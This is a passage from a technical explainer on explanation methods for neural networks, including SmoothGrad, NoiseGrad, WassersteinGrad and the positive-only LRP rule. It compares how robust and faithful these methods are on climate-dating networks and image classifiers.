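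Expressing $\sigma$ in standard deviations of the data avoids this problem. *BayesGrad* also stopped basing the noise level on the range, and used one fixed level for all inputs because this was more stable in its experiments.

### Inputs that resemble no real data

White noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each cell makes neighbouring cells differ by about 7 standard deviations, whereas neighbours on real temperature maps are nearly the same. The added noise has a length of about 585, five times that of the original map. The training data contains nothing like these inputs, so training gives us little reason to trust the network's gradients there.

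How much this matters depends on what the network responds to. Suppose every cell warms by 0.15 standard deviations per decade. The average maps of two successive decades are then $0.15 \times 117 \approx 17.5$ apart, while the noise along the direction between them has a standard deviation of only 5, less than a third of that distance. The noise would barely affect a network that used only global warmth, and its class peaks would mostly survive. The noise level in the peak example is the noise along the direction that the network uses, so that example's row for 5 need not apply to noise of 5 in every cell.

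Other neurons may be much more sensitive. If a neuron's weight vector has length 1, the static adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to its input signal, whatever pattern the neuron responds to. Suppose the signal for the real map is −1, so the neuron is off and adds nothing to the gradient. With the noise added, the neuron is on in 42% of the copies and its average output is 1.5. The averaged gradient then includes this neuron's weights, even though the neuron played no part in the decision for the real map.

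White noise falls mostly in directions where plain training leaves the first layer's random starting weights unchanged, so the weights it acts on may mean very little. The noise can add patterns that no real map contains, and these can switch neurons on and off, changing which random weights enter the explanation.

Sarpong and Commey list unrealistic inputs among the problems caused by the choice of perturbations. For a climate network, it would help to report the share of noisy copies that the network still assigns to the original decade, and the average shift in their predicted year. If it assigns most copies of a 1998 map to the 2040s, the noise is too strong or has the wrong pattern.

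### Drawing the noise from an ensemble

White noise lacks the broad patterns of real weather, but a climate ensemble contains thousands of examples of these patterns. Subtracting the ensemble average for a given year from each member's map for that year gives a set of weather anomalies, which SmoothGrad can add to the input in place of random numbers.

Adding a whole anomaly to a map would double the variance of its weather and make many of the copies too extreme. A mixture avoids this:

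$$x^{(i)} = F_t + \sqrt{1-s^2}\; V_{m,t} + s\, V_i$$

Here $F_t$ is the forced signal, $V_{m,t}$ is the map's own weather, and $V_i$ is an anomaly drawn from another member. The noise level is now $s$, between 0 and 1. If the two anomalies are independent and equally variable, the mixture has the same variance as ordinary weather, because $(1-s^2) + s^2 = 1$.

At $s = 0$ this is the original map. At $s = 1$ the new weather has completely replaced the old, so the average no longer depends on the weather of one ensemble member. Ordinary SmoothGrad can't remove that dependence, since every noisy copy contains the same $V_{m,t}$. But the result at $s = 1$ explains how the network responds to the climate of 1998 in general, so a researcher who wants to know why the network misdated one particular map from that year needs a smaller $s$.

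A theorem from Agarwal and colleagues helps interpret such a map. For bell-curve noise with any invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, they prove that SmoothGrad with unlimited draws equals

$$\Sigma^{-1}\, \text{cov}\left(a, f(a)\right)$$

where $a$ is the noisy input. These are the coefficients of the linear model that best fits the network's scores on the noisy copies. With white noise, SmoothGrad describes how the network responds to static. With noise drawn from an ensemble, it describes the response to plausible changes in the weather. (A covariance matrix estimated from 6,440 maps on a grid of 13,680 cells is not invertible, so many linear models would fit equally well. The average gradient still exists, but it is not the only best fit.)

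The stability bound also holds for correlated noise if we measure the tester's change in standard deviations of the noise along the direction of that change. Averaging over ensemble noise therefore protects the map against changes that resemble weather, but not against white noise, because the draws barely vary in most of white noise's directions. Such an explanation could score badly on the usual robustness test and still be the better choice for someone who wants the same explanation from different ensemble members. A fair test would replace the input's weather with that of ensemble members that weren't used to generate the draws.

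This proposal still needs testing. An average over 40 members still contains weather with about 16% of its original standard deviation, so it only approximates $F_t$. There is only one observed history, so a researcher working with observations would have to take anomalies from a climate model and assume that its weather is realistic. Realistic noise also may not remove leftover random weights from the map.

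### When noise moves the highlighted area

Averaging may also blur a map because the noise shifts the positions of its features. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) make this argument about weather forecasting in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*. If one noisy copy highlights a grid point and another highlights the point next to it, the ordinary average shows two faint spots instead of one strong one.

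They trace the shifts to common parts of forecasting networks. In max pooling, only the largest value in a small window passes to the next layer, and the gradient flows back only to that cell. Suppose two cells have values 1.0 and 0.9, and each receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second cell becomes larger in about 36% of the copies, and the whole gradient moves there. Attention layers, which set how much each location draws on every other, can also switch to different locations after a small change in the input.

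Essafouri and colleagues tested this on a network that forecasts French weather on a 512 × 640 grid with cells about 2.5 km wide. They explained the predicted rainfall around Paris in terms of the west-to-east wind high in the atmosphere, and added noise only to that wind field. For noise levels below 40% of the field's range, the forecast error rose by less than 1%, but the centre of the area highlighted by the explanation moved by 10 to 15 km on average. The highest point on the explanation map moved by up to about 32 km for forecasts one hour ahead and 115 km for forecasts five hours ahead. Noise that barely changes the prediction can therefore still shift the explanation.

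The alternative, WassersteinGrad, takes the absolute values of each noisy map and scales them to add up to 1, so that each map is like a pile of sand spread over the grid. It then looks for the pile that takes the least work to rearrange into all the others, where moving sand twice as far takes four times the work. If two maps each had a single spot, four cells apart, the result would be one spot halfway between them. In practice, the algorithm approximates this solution, which adds some blur. Taking absolute values loses the signs, but a variant restores them by multiplying the result by the original gradient.

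They compared the methods on 100 heavy-rain events, with 20 draws and noise at 20% of the range. For forecasts one hour ahead, they report that WassersteinGrad scored about 21 times better than SmoothGrad on a robustness metric that measures how much the pattern of the map changes, ignoring its overall size. Their check of the settings on the 25 wettest events suggests a smaller gain. With the same settings, WassersteinGrad scored 0.35 on those events, six times better than SmoothGrad's 2.1 on the full set.

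Part of the gain in robustness comes from blur. Increasing the algorithm's smoothing parameter from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the robustness score from 0.35 to 0.06 (lower is better), but also made the map more spread out. Faithfulness improved much less. Five hours ahead, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.017. WassersteinGrad also took twice as long to compute.

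Sideways shifts make an average less sharp but don't necessarily make it unstable. Although weather is highly variable, SmoothGrad was more stable than Integrated Gradients for forecasts one hour ahead, scoring 0.046 against 0.080 on the ordinary Local Lipschitz Estimate, where lower is better.

The argument also applies only partly to Bommer and colleagues' networks. Their convolutional network uses max pooling over windows of just 2 × 2 cells, so pooling can move the gradient by at most one cell in each direction. Their fully connected network has neither pooling nor attention.

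### How much smoothing costs in faithfulness

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between the original network and the blurred one that SmoothGrad explains. This explanation gap is the squared difference between the two networks' gradients, added up over the data. For the peaked class at $x = 1$, the squared difference is 0.11 with a noise level of 1 and 0.36 with a noise level of 5, which is almost all of the original network's squared slope.

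For many explanation methods the substitute network is only implicit, so the gap is estimated by comparing the amount of fine detail in a method's map with the amount in the plain gradient map. SmoothGrad reduced the measured detail by about 27% for a convolutional network with rectifiers, 6% for a larger pretrained one (ResNet50), and less than 1% for an attention-based vision transformer. The effect of the same method can therefore vary widely between networks.

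Mehrpanah and colleagues' estimate ignores where in the map the detail is. They see this as an advantage, but it means that a map shifted by 30 km would show no gap, even though the shift would matter to someone explaining a forecast.

They also trained the first convolutional network with a rounded version of the rectifier. Its plain gradient map had less fine detail (0.202 on their scale) than the original network's SmoothGrad map (0.286). The plain gradient map also explained the network itself rather than a blurred version of it. Where retraining is possible, a smoother network may be better than more noise.

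Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, use noisy copies without averaging the maps. They first mark each pixel in each copy as important or unimportant, depending on whether it ranks in the top $K$% of the map. If a pixel has the same label with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, they prove that this majority label can't change for any input within a distance of

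$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Pixels that don't reach the threshold get no label, so the reader can see where the copies disagree. An average would hide this disagreement behind a middling value.

This method has the same trade-off as SmoothGrad. Anani and colleagues note that more noise widens the guaranteed distance but degrades the network's performance. In the climate test, white noise of 0.1 per cell has a length of 11.7. With $\sigma = 5$, a grid cell's label would have to stay the same in about 99% of the copies to be guaranteed against that noise. With $\sigma = 1$, no realistic number of copies could establish the guarantee.

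The large image benchmark by Klein and colleagues measured SmoothGrad's effect on many metrics. With input times gradient as the base method, the average over the faithfulness metrics barely changed, from 0.391 to 0.398. But some individual scores changed much more. Faithfulness Estimate went from 0.350 to 0.640, and ROAD went from 0.477 to 0.243. A study that used only one of these two metrics could have reported a large effect.

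SmoothGrad had little effect on robustness. The Local Lipschitz Estimate went from 0.467 to 0.462 for input times gradient and from 0.317 to 0.320 for Integrated Gradients. These results don't test the stability bound directly, because Klein and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to five contribution methods, not to the plain gradient. A contribution map also changes when the input values that multiply the gradient change, which averaging the gradient doesn't prevent. In a separate test with Expected Gradients, adding noise to the images did improve robustness significantly.

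### Trying several noise levels

Since no percentage works for every dataset, a user can try a series of levels, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations of the data. At each level, it helps to record four things on inputs set aside for this purpose:

- the share of noisy copies that keep the predicted class
- the blurred network's score for that class
- the length of the averaged map before scaling
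- the robustness of the map after scaling

The map's length can reveal whether positive and negative evidence are cancelling. At high noise levels, the slope of the peaked class shrinks roughly as $1/\sigma^3$, while the slope of the last class in the row shrinks only as $1/\sigma$. If doubling the noise cuts the map to about an eighth of its length, the evidence is probably cancelling, and the user should then reduce the noise or explain the predicted year instead.

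If scaled robustness improves while the class and the length stay about the same, the extra noise is probably removing jagged detail. If robustness improves only before scaling, the map may just be fading. If the scaled map gets less stable as the noise increases, the user should repeat the test with more draws before concluding that the data are the cause. Agarwal and colleagues found that lower noise levels needed fewer draws to produce stable maps, so using the same number of draws at every level can make a high noise level look worse than it is.

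## Perturbing the weights and choosing the number of draws

In the 2023 climate results, SmoothGrad tied with the gradient, and only the two methods that add noise to the weights did badly. Their inventors had found the opposite on images, where weight noise made explanations much more stable. Part of the conflict may come from the number of draws, because an average over too few draws changes each time it is computed, even for the same input.

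### What weight noise should do

When a network gives a class a probability close to 1, its gradient is often uninformative, because small changes to the input barely affect the probability and the slope is close to zero. The probability changes fastest at the decision boundary, and NoiseGrad is meant to bring that boundary to the input.

Suppose the two-feature model $x_1 - x_2$ picks one class when its score is positive and another when it is negative. The input $(1, 0.9)$ has a score of 0.1, so it lies close to the boundary. Multiplying the weights by 0.9 and 1.1 changes the score to −0.09, so the boundary has moved past the input. With a noise level of 0.25, the score changes sign in about 38% of draws. For the input $(1, -1)$, whose score is 2, it almost never does.

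The noise has to be strong enough that some of the perturbed networks have a decision boundary near the input. Multiplying the weights by random numbers is a crude way to generate plausible alternative networks, but when Bykov and colleagues compared it with two more careful approximations on photographs, the explanation maps looked only slightly different.

In the first layer, weight noise acts much like input noise. A neuron there adds up products $w_i x_i$, so multiplying the weight by $\eta_i$ changes the sum in the same way as multiplying the input by $\eta_i$. Weight noise of 0.25 therefore acts like input noise with a standard deviation of $0.25\,|x_i|$, drawn separately for each neuron. A typical standardised temperature has a magnitude of about 1, so this is much weaker than SmoothGrad's noise in the climate study, which was probably several standard deviations. NoiseGrad should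 switch fewer first-layer neurons on or off, and so smooth less there. But unlike SmoothGrad, it also changes the weights that make up the gradient.

### The 5% rule

Bykov and colleagues recommend choosing $\sigma$ so that the network loses about 5% of its accuracy above chance. They define the relative accuracy drop as

$$AD(\sigma) = 1 - \frac{ACC(\sigma) - ACC(\infty)}{ACC(0) - ACC(\infty)}$$

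where $ACC(\sigma)$ is the accuracy at noise level $\sigma$ and $ACC(\infty)$ is the accuracy of guessing. With 20 equally likely decades, guessing is right 5% of the time. A network with 65% accuracy is 60 points above that, and 95% of 60 is 57, so its accuracy may fall to 62%.

They based the rule on a score for how well the maps highlighted the right part of an image, not on how stable the explanations were. As the weight noise increased, this score generally rose until the accuracy drop reached about 5%, and then fell.

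The rule also means something different when many inputs already lie near a boundary. Even the middle of a decade is only five years from a boundary, and the climate networks' typical error is four to five years, so nearly every temperature map lies within about one typical error of one. Noise can push a correctly dated map into the wrong decade or a wrongly dated map into the right one, and the change in accuracy reflects only the difference between these two counts.

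A small drop in accuracy can hide many changed predictions. As a rough model, suppose the errors in the predicted year follow a bell curve and the network picks the decade that contains the predicted year. An accuracy of 65% then corresponds to a typical error of 4.4 years. To lower the accuracy to 62%, the weight noise has to shift the predicted years at random, typically by about 1.8 years. That shift would change the predicted decade for about 15% of the maps.

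The image classifier in Bykov and colleagues' main experiment was right 98.5% of the time on ten classes, and the rule allows its accuracy to fall to about 94%. Since almost every prediction starts out right, at most about 7% of predictions can change. The same 5% limit can therefore allow twice as many changed decisions in the climate task, where the boundaries were already close and there was less to gain from moving them. For ordered classes such as decades, setting the noise by the share of predictions that change, or by the shift in the predicted year, would be more informative.

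The original rule was to add enough noise to cause a drop of around 5%, so that some boundaries would come close to the input. In 2024, Bommer and colleagues changed this to "at most 5%", which adding no noise at all would satisfy.

Bykov and colleagues give two recipes for setting FusionGrad's noise. The first halves both the input noise and the weight noise. The second fixes the input noise at 10% of the range and adjusts the weight noise until the two together cause a 5% drop. The 2023 climate settings match the halving recipe exactly. In the 2024 settings, the input noise no longer matches, because Bommer and colleagues lowered only SmoothGrad's input noise.

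### The contrary result on images

Bykov and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted over small colour photographs. They chose the photographs at random, so the background gave no clue to the digit. They explained 256 test images, altered each one ten times by up to 0.2 per pixel, and recorded the largest change in the explanation. They later repeated the test with other base methods and with 250 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These are the Max-Sensitivity scores, where lower is better:

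| Images and base method | Base method alone | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, gradient | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Digits, Integrated Gradients | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Digits, GradientSHAP | 0.197 | 0.153 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
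| ImageNet, GradientSHAP | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

GradientSHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients over random reference points. NoiseGrad and FusionGrad were more stable than the base method in all six comparisons. On digits, with the gradient as the base method, NoiseGrad cut the largest change by 71% and FusionGrad by 80%. SmoothGrad beat NoiseGrad in two of the ImageNet comparisons, so weight noise isn't always better than input noise.

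The digit experiment differs from the climate study in several ways:

| | Digits on photographs | Climate study, fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Network | nine layers with skip connections | small, with no skip connections |
| Classes | 10 distinct digits | 20 successive decades |
| Test accuracy | 98.5% | 65% in 2023, 67% in 2024 |
| Explanation maps | absolute values | positive and negative values |
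| Test noise per feature | uniform, up to 0.2 | bell curve, standard deviation 0.1 |
| Metric | Max-Sensitivity | Average Sensitivity and Local Lipschitz Estimate |

The size of the test noise probably did not cause the conflict, because uniform noise of up to 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.115. Network depth could matter more, because a small network may gain little from the smoothing and still be harmed by the scatter in the weights.

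The random photographs are also a form of data noise. Three quarters of each image had nothing to do with the digit and changed completely from one image to the next. NoiseGrad still helped, so variable inputs alone aren't enough to make it unstable. However, the digits were easy to recognise, unlike the decades.

Nobody outside the original group seems to have published a replication of the robustness comparison. The climate study comes closest, but two of its authors, Anna Hedström and Marina Höhne, also co-wrote the NoiseGrad paper. The NoiseGrad paper tested explanations only on images and a two-dimensional toy problem, and left time series and text to future work, although Hedström says in *shining a light into the black box of ai systems*, an article from the Berlin AI institute BIFOLD, that the methods were designed to work "regardless of whether the input is an image, text, or number".

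### Two averages of the same input

Each draw gives a map that differs from the average over infinitely many draws. Let $s$ be the typical length of that difference (the root mean square), which we can call the scatter of one draw. If the draws are independent, their errors partly cancel, and an average over $M$ draws has a typical error of $s/\sqrt{M}$. Two separate averages each have this error. Squared errors add, so the typical distance between the two averages is

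$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{M} + \frac{s^2}{M}} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{M}}$$

This is the self-difference, how much the explanation changes when nothing else does. It is 32% of the scatter with 20 draws and 12% with 150.

A robustness test that uses new draws for each altered input includes the self-difference in its score. If the exact average moves by $d$ when the input changes, the typical measured movement is about

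$$\sqrt{d^2 + \frac{2s^2}{M}}$$

Reducing the test noise shrinks $d$ but not the second term. Averaging over ten alterations doesn't remove that term either, because each alteration contributes a positive length.

This is clearest in a linear model, where SmoothGrad leaves the gradient unchanged for any number of draws. With NoiseGrad at $\sigma = 0.25$, a single draw scatters by 25% of the map's length. With 20 draws, two NoiseGrad maps of the same input differ by $0.25 \times 0.32$, or about 8% of that length. The gradient and SmoothGrad get perfect robustness scores and NoiseGrad doesn't, although nothing about the data or the decision is uncertain.

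Bykov and colleagues saw something similar in a toy problem with two classes of points on a plane. Where the plain gradient was constant, SmoothGrad's was constant too, but NoiseGrad's differed slightly from point to point. Drawing new weight noise at each point would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if the perturbed networks' outputs bend in slightly different places.

The boundary effect that NoiseGrad relies on can increase the scatter. When the signal comes from a few unusual draws, the method needs many draws to be repeatable. Suppose 5% of the perturbed networks have a boundary close to the input and a slope of 1 there, while the rest have a slope of 0. The exact average is 0.05, but 36% of all sets of 20 draws contain no network with a slope of 1 and give an average of 0. A set with two of them gives 0.1.

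### Could this explain the 2023 scores?

The linear example has the same pattern as the 2023 results for the fully connected network. Sampling error could therefore explain those results without internal variability. This is an inference from the formula, and Bommer and colleagues did not test it.

The answer depends on whether the study's code drew new multipliers for each altered map, which neither version of the study says. The study used Quantus, a library of evaluation metrics whose tutorial wraps FusionGrad in a custom explanation function. The corresponding function for NoiseGrad in the study's code should show how the multipliers were drawn. If that function samples them itself and nothing resets the random seed, every new explanation uses new networks.

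The size of the effect is a problem for this explanation. If the values in a climate map follow a bell curve, the map has a length of about 29 after scaling. 8% of that is 2.3, which is only 5% of the random map's movement, but NoiseGrad moved 58% as much as the random map in 2023. For sampling error alone to produce 58%, one draw would have to scatter by about four times the length of the exact average. That could happen if the disturbed networks disagreed about the decade and their maps mostly cancelled out, but nobody has measured this.

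FusionGrad's score is also hard to explain. It used half as much weight noise as NoiseGrad, which in a linear model would halve its self-difference, yet the two methods scored almost the same. FusionGrad also used only 20 input draws, which adds some sampling error. But even if all of SmoothGrad's movement came from sampling, cutting its draws from 150 to 20 at the same scatter would raise that movement to only about 28% of the random map's.

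The 2024 results are easier to reconcile with redrawn noise. If the gradient moves 10% as much as the random map, adding a self-difference of 5% raises this to only about 11%, which would barely change the scores. FusionGrad was more stable than NoiseGrad on the convolutional network. Sampling error could also help explain this, since FusionGrad had less weight noise, but so could the smoothing from FusionGrad's input noise.

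### When the true slope almost disappears

SmoothGrad can have the same problem on a network that isn't linear. In the peaked-class example, strong input noise leaves a very small average slope because positive and negative slopes cancel. The individual slopes don't shrink nearly as much:

| Noise level | Exact average slope | Scatter of one draw | Error after 150 draws | Draws for a self-difference of 10% |
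|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.48 | 0.16 | 0.013 | 23 |
| 1 | −0.28 | 0.33 | 0.027 | 285 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.36 | 0.029 | 4,000 |
| 5 | −0.007 | 0.26 | 0.021 | 250,000 |

At a noise level of 5, the error after 150 draws is about three times the slope, and the average has the wrong sign in more than a third of runs. A tester would see an unstable explanation even though the exact average is very stable. More draws would fix this in principle, but 250,000 draws per map is rarely practical, so reducing the noise is the better remedy.

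Greater internal variability can raise or lower the sampling error by changing the scatter per draw. A network that has fitted the weather of particular years may need more draws, while one that has learned wider peaks should need fewer. In an experiment that scales the weather up and down, researchers should record the scatter at each step, or they might mistake a shortage of draws for a direct effect of the data.

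### Separating the draws from the input

The simplest check is to explain the same input twice with different random seeds. The two maps need the same scaling as in the robustness test, because dividing a map by its largest value can magnify the difference between them. If they differ about as much as maps do after the input changes, the robustness test is mostly measuring variation between random draws.

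Subtracting squares also separates the two effects approximately. If the map moves by a root-mean-square distance of 5 over many repeats when the input is altered, and by 4 when it isn't, the alteration accounts for a movement of $\sqrt{5^2 - 4^2} = 3$. This doesn't work for the maximum that the Local Lipschitz Estimate uses.

A better test uses the same random draws for both the original and the altered input. For NoiseGrad, the tester creates one set of perturbed networks and uses each network to explain both inputs. For SmoothGrad, the tester adds the same random numbers to both inputs. In the linear model, NoiseGrad's measured change then drops from 8% to zero, the correct value.

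Reusing the same draws helps less when the noise is far too strong. In the peaked-class example at a noise level of 5, moving the input from 1 to 1.1 changes the exact slope by 0.0007. With 150 new draws for each input, the sampling error in that change is 0.030. Reusing the draws cuts the error to 0.0026, still almost four times the exact change.

Reusing the draws also doesn't make the published map reproducible. Another researcher with a different seed will get a different map, so the self-difference still needs to be reported alongside the robustness score. To bring it down to a target $t$, one can estimate the scatter $s$ from a first batch of draws and choose

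$$M = 2\left(\frac{s}{t}\right)^2$$

For NoiseGrad on the linear model, 50 draws give a self-difference of 5%, 100 draws give 3.5%, and 1% takes 1,250.

Drawing the noise in opposite pairs can reduce the number of draws needed. For every multiplier $\eta$, the user also runs a network with $2 - \eta$, so 1.2 is paired with 0.8. In a linear model, each pair averages to exactly the original gradient. In a real network, only part of the error cancels, but pairing doesn't change the average over all possible draws because the bell curve is symmetric around 1.

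How much time extra draws take depends on the base method. With 100 draws on an 18-layer image network, Bykov and colleagues found NoiseGrad about 7.5 times slower than SmoothGrad for the gradient and twice as slow for Integrated Gradients, because NoiseGrad needs a random number for every weight. Reusing one set of perturbed networks for all inputs avoids most of this extra time.

### How quickly averages settle

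Bykov and colleagues note that the error falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$ however many features or weights there are, so halving it takes four times as many draws. They recommend 25 to 50 draws for NoiseGrad and ten of each kind for FusionGrad. They based this on looking at the maps, which stopped changing visibly at 25 draws on two photographs. In the linear example, the self-difference at 25 draws is still 7%, which is hard to see in a picture but will show up in a robustness metric.

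Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied the same question for layer-wise relevance propagation. They prove that its averages also converge at a rate of $1/\sqrt{M}$. If every value in a map lies within a range of width $R$, then with probability at least $1 - p$ a given value is within $t$ of its exact average after

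$$M = \frac{R^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{p}$$

draws. For the gradient, their bound on $R$ grows with the size of the weights in every layer. For the positive-only rule, $R$ is at most 1 whatever the weights are, if the relevance at the output adds up to 1. A network that became steeper by fitting noisy data would therefore not need more draws under this bound.

The bound is too loose for choosing $M$ in practice. On a climate grid, a total relevance of 1 spread over 13,680 cells averages about 0.00007 per cell. Guaranteeing an error no larger than that in one cell, with 95% probability, would take about 350 million draws. Real maps should need far fewer draws, because their values rarely come near the extremes the bound allows for.

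Binder and colleagues also measured the self-difference directly. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three pretrained networks, computed two separate averages for each photograph, and compared them after 25, 50 and 100 draws. The raw differences were hundreds or thousands of times larger for the gradient than for the positive-only rule, but the two kinds of map have different units, so they divided each averaged map by its length. They did not divide by the largest value, which is the climate study's method, because outliers affect it too much.

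After this scaling, with random noise added to the photographs, the gradient's self-difference at 25 draws was still 2.2 to 3.3 times that of the positive-only rule, depending on the network. At 100 draws, it was 3.1 to 5 times that of the rule. The gap may have grown because the researchers squared the gradients before averaging, which gives extreme draws more weight. The climate study's SmoothGrad averages signed gradients, so these ratios may not apply to it.

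A variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that also counts negative contributions had a smaller advantage. On ResNet-50, it was no more repeatable than the squared gradient at 25 draws, and at 100 draws the squared gradient's self-difference was only 1.3 times the variant's. Much of the positive-only rule's advantage on that network therefore seems to come from leaving out negative contributions.

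## Counting only positive contributions

Leaving out negative contributions can make an explanation map more stable without adding noise or sampling repeatedly. This made the positive-only rule the most robust method on the fully connected network in the 2023 climate results. But the same omission can also make the maps nearly independent of which decade the network predicted.

### Passing relevance back through the network

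Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of one class and divides it among the input features, one layer at a time:

1. Run the network on the input and record every neuron's output.
2. Give the output neuron for the explained class a relevance equal to its score, and give the other output neurons a relevance of zero.
3. For each neuron $j$, compute the contribution of each neuron $i$ in the layer below. This is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, the lower neuron's output times the weight between the two.
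4. Divide the relevance $R_j$ among the lower neurons according to their contributions.
5. Add up what each lower neuron receives, and repeat until the relevance reaches the input.

The variants differ in how they divide the relevance in step 4. The plain rule uses each contribution as a fraction of the total, with its sign:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

In a network made of linear layers, rectifiers and max pooling, this gives the same map as input times gradient, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf note in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). If we ignore biases (constants that neurons add to their sums), the denominator is the neuron's own output. An active neuron's relevance is its output times the score's sensitivity to that output, so dividing by the output leaves only the sensitivity. Accordingly, the two methods got the same scores on both robustness metrics in the 2023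 climate results.

The positive-only rule replaces every negative contribution with zero before dividing. With $z^+ = \max(0, z)$,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j$$

Its formal name, LRP-α1β0, comes from a family of rules that multiply the positive shares by $\alpha$ and subtract the negative shares multiplied by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\beta = 0$ removes the negative part.

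### One neuron under both rules

Suppose three inputs contribute 3.0, −2.9 and 0.1 to a neuron, and a small change in the input turns the −2.9 into −2.8. We divide each map by its largest value:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 3.0, −2.9, 0.1 | 3.0, −2.8, 0.1 |
| Neuron's output | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Plain rule | (1, −0.97, 0.03) | (1, −0.93, 0.03) |
| Positive-only rule | (1, 0, 0.03) | (1, 0, 0.03) |

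The output has risen by half, but the positive-only map is the same. It would also be the same if the −2.9 became −1.0 and the output rose to 2.1. A researcher looking at this map couldn't tell that the second input had nearly cancelled the first.

This stability holds only while the neuron stays active. If the −2.9 became −3.2, the sum would be −0.1, and a rectifier would set the neuron's output to zero. The neuron would then receive no relevance, and its whole contribution to the map would disappear.

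In their climate study, Bommer and colleagues scale negative values separately, so both plain maps would become (1, −1, 0.03). The plain rule would then look as stable as the positive-only rule in this example, but it would look less stable if several negative contributions changed by different proportions.

### Why the shares steady the map

The positive-only rule divides the neuron's relevance into shares of 0.97, 0 and 0.03. Its shares are never negative and add up to one. The plain rule's shares also add up to one, but they are 15, −14.5 and 0.5, because the rule divides by the small output left after the contributions cancel.

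Suppose a change higher up in the network gives this neuron an extra 0.01 of relevance. Under the positive-only rule, the relevance of the three inputs changes by 0.01 in total. Under the plain rule, the three inputs change by 0.15, −0.145 and 0.005, which add up to 0.30 if we ignore the signs.

Each neuron's list of shares covers the neurons in the layer below. At every layer, the positive-only rule averages these lists, weighting each by its neuron's relevance. A change in relevance therefore can't grow as it passes down through the layers, although the shares themselves can still change when the input does.

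Even a modest role for negative contributions weakens this guarantee. Binder and colleagues bound the range of values in a map at 1 for the positive-only rule at any depth, but at 48 for the variant with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ in a three-layer network. Real maps may stay far inside that range, but the negative terms leave much more room for cancellation.

The map can still change from one ensemble member to another. In the earlier example with shared noise, two members with the same signal had contributions of $(1.67, -0.89)$ and $(-0.56, 0.89)$. The positive-only rule turns these into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ after scaling. A change in the weather alone moves all the credit from the feature with the signal to the feature without it.

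### How later layers lose their influence

Repeated averaging can also remove the differences between explanations of different decisions. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The left one passes 60% of its relevance to the left neuron below and 40% to the right one, and the right one does the reverse. If the explained class starts with all its relevance on the left, the next three layers receive $(0.6, 0.4)$, $(0.52, 0.48)$ and $(0.504, 0.496)$. A class that starts with everything on the right ends up at $(0.496, 0.504)$, so after three layers the two maps are almost identical.

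Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this. As relevance passes through more layers with non-negative shares, the result approaches a fixed pattern, and the later layers can change only its overall size. The theorem requires the shares to converge to a limit, and excludes limits in which two neurons pass their relevance to entirely separate sets of neurons. Scaling the map removes the differences in size, so the map no longer depends on the later layers. The gradient doesn't converge like this, because its weights can be negative.

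The proof concerns an infinite number of layers, so the researchers also measured how quickly the effect appears in practice. They replaced the relevance near the output with two different sets of random numbers and passed each set back to the input. With the positive-only rule, the two resulting maps had almost the same pattern even in a six-layer network, with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 (1 means the patterns are identical).

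They also tested a larger network, VGG-16, by explaining both classes in a photograph of a cat and a dog. The two maps looked the same, and the absolute differences between them came to just 0.00037 after scaling, so the map for "cat" explained "dog" equally well.

### What the rule cost in the climate study

The climate networks are shallower than VGG-16, but the positive-only rule had the lowest randomization scores there too. In the 2024 results for the fully connected network, its skill score was about 0.58 when Bommer and colleagues scrambled the weights and 0.1 when they explained a different decade. Subtracting a score from 1 gives the correlation between the original map and the new one, so a map that never changes scores 0. After scrambling, the rule's maps still had a correlation of about 0.42 with the originals, compared with about 0.01 for the best method. Its maps for different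 decades had a correlation of about 0.9.

Similar decades may rightly have similar explanations, but that can't account for all of the overlap, because the best method's maps had a correlation of about 0.42 on the same comparison.

The loss in faithfulness depended on the metric. In the 2023 results, the positive-only rule scored 0.36 on Faithfulness Correlation, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for the other contribution methods. On ROAD it scored 0.91, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for the other contribution methods and 0.66 for the gradient. Bommer and colleagues attribute this difference to which cells each metric replaces. ROAD replaces high-ranked cells, which the positive-only rule is designed to find, while Faithfulness Correlation replaces random cells, some of which count against the decision.

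For the single neuron, removing the input that contributes 3.0 lowers the sum, as expected from the positive-only map. Removing the input that contributes −2.9 raises the sum from 0.2 to 3.1, although the map gives that input a value of zero. The rule can be good at finding supporting evidence but still predict poorly what happens when an arbitrary part of the input changes. In 2024 its faithfulness skill was at most 0.42, compared with up to 0.6 for the best contribution methods.

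### The dispute over randomization tests

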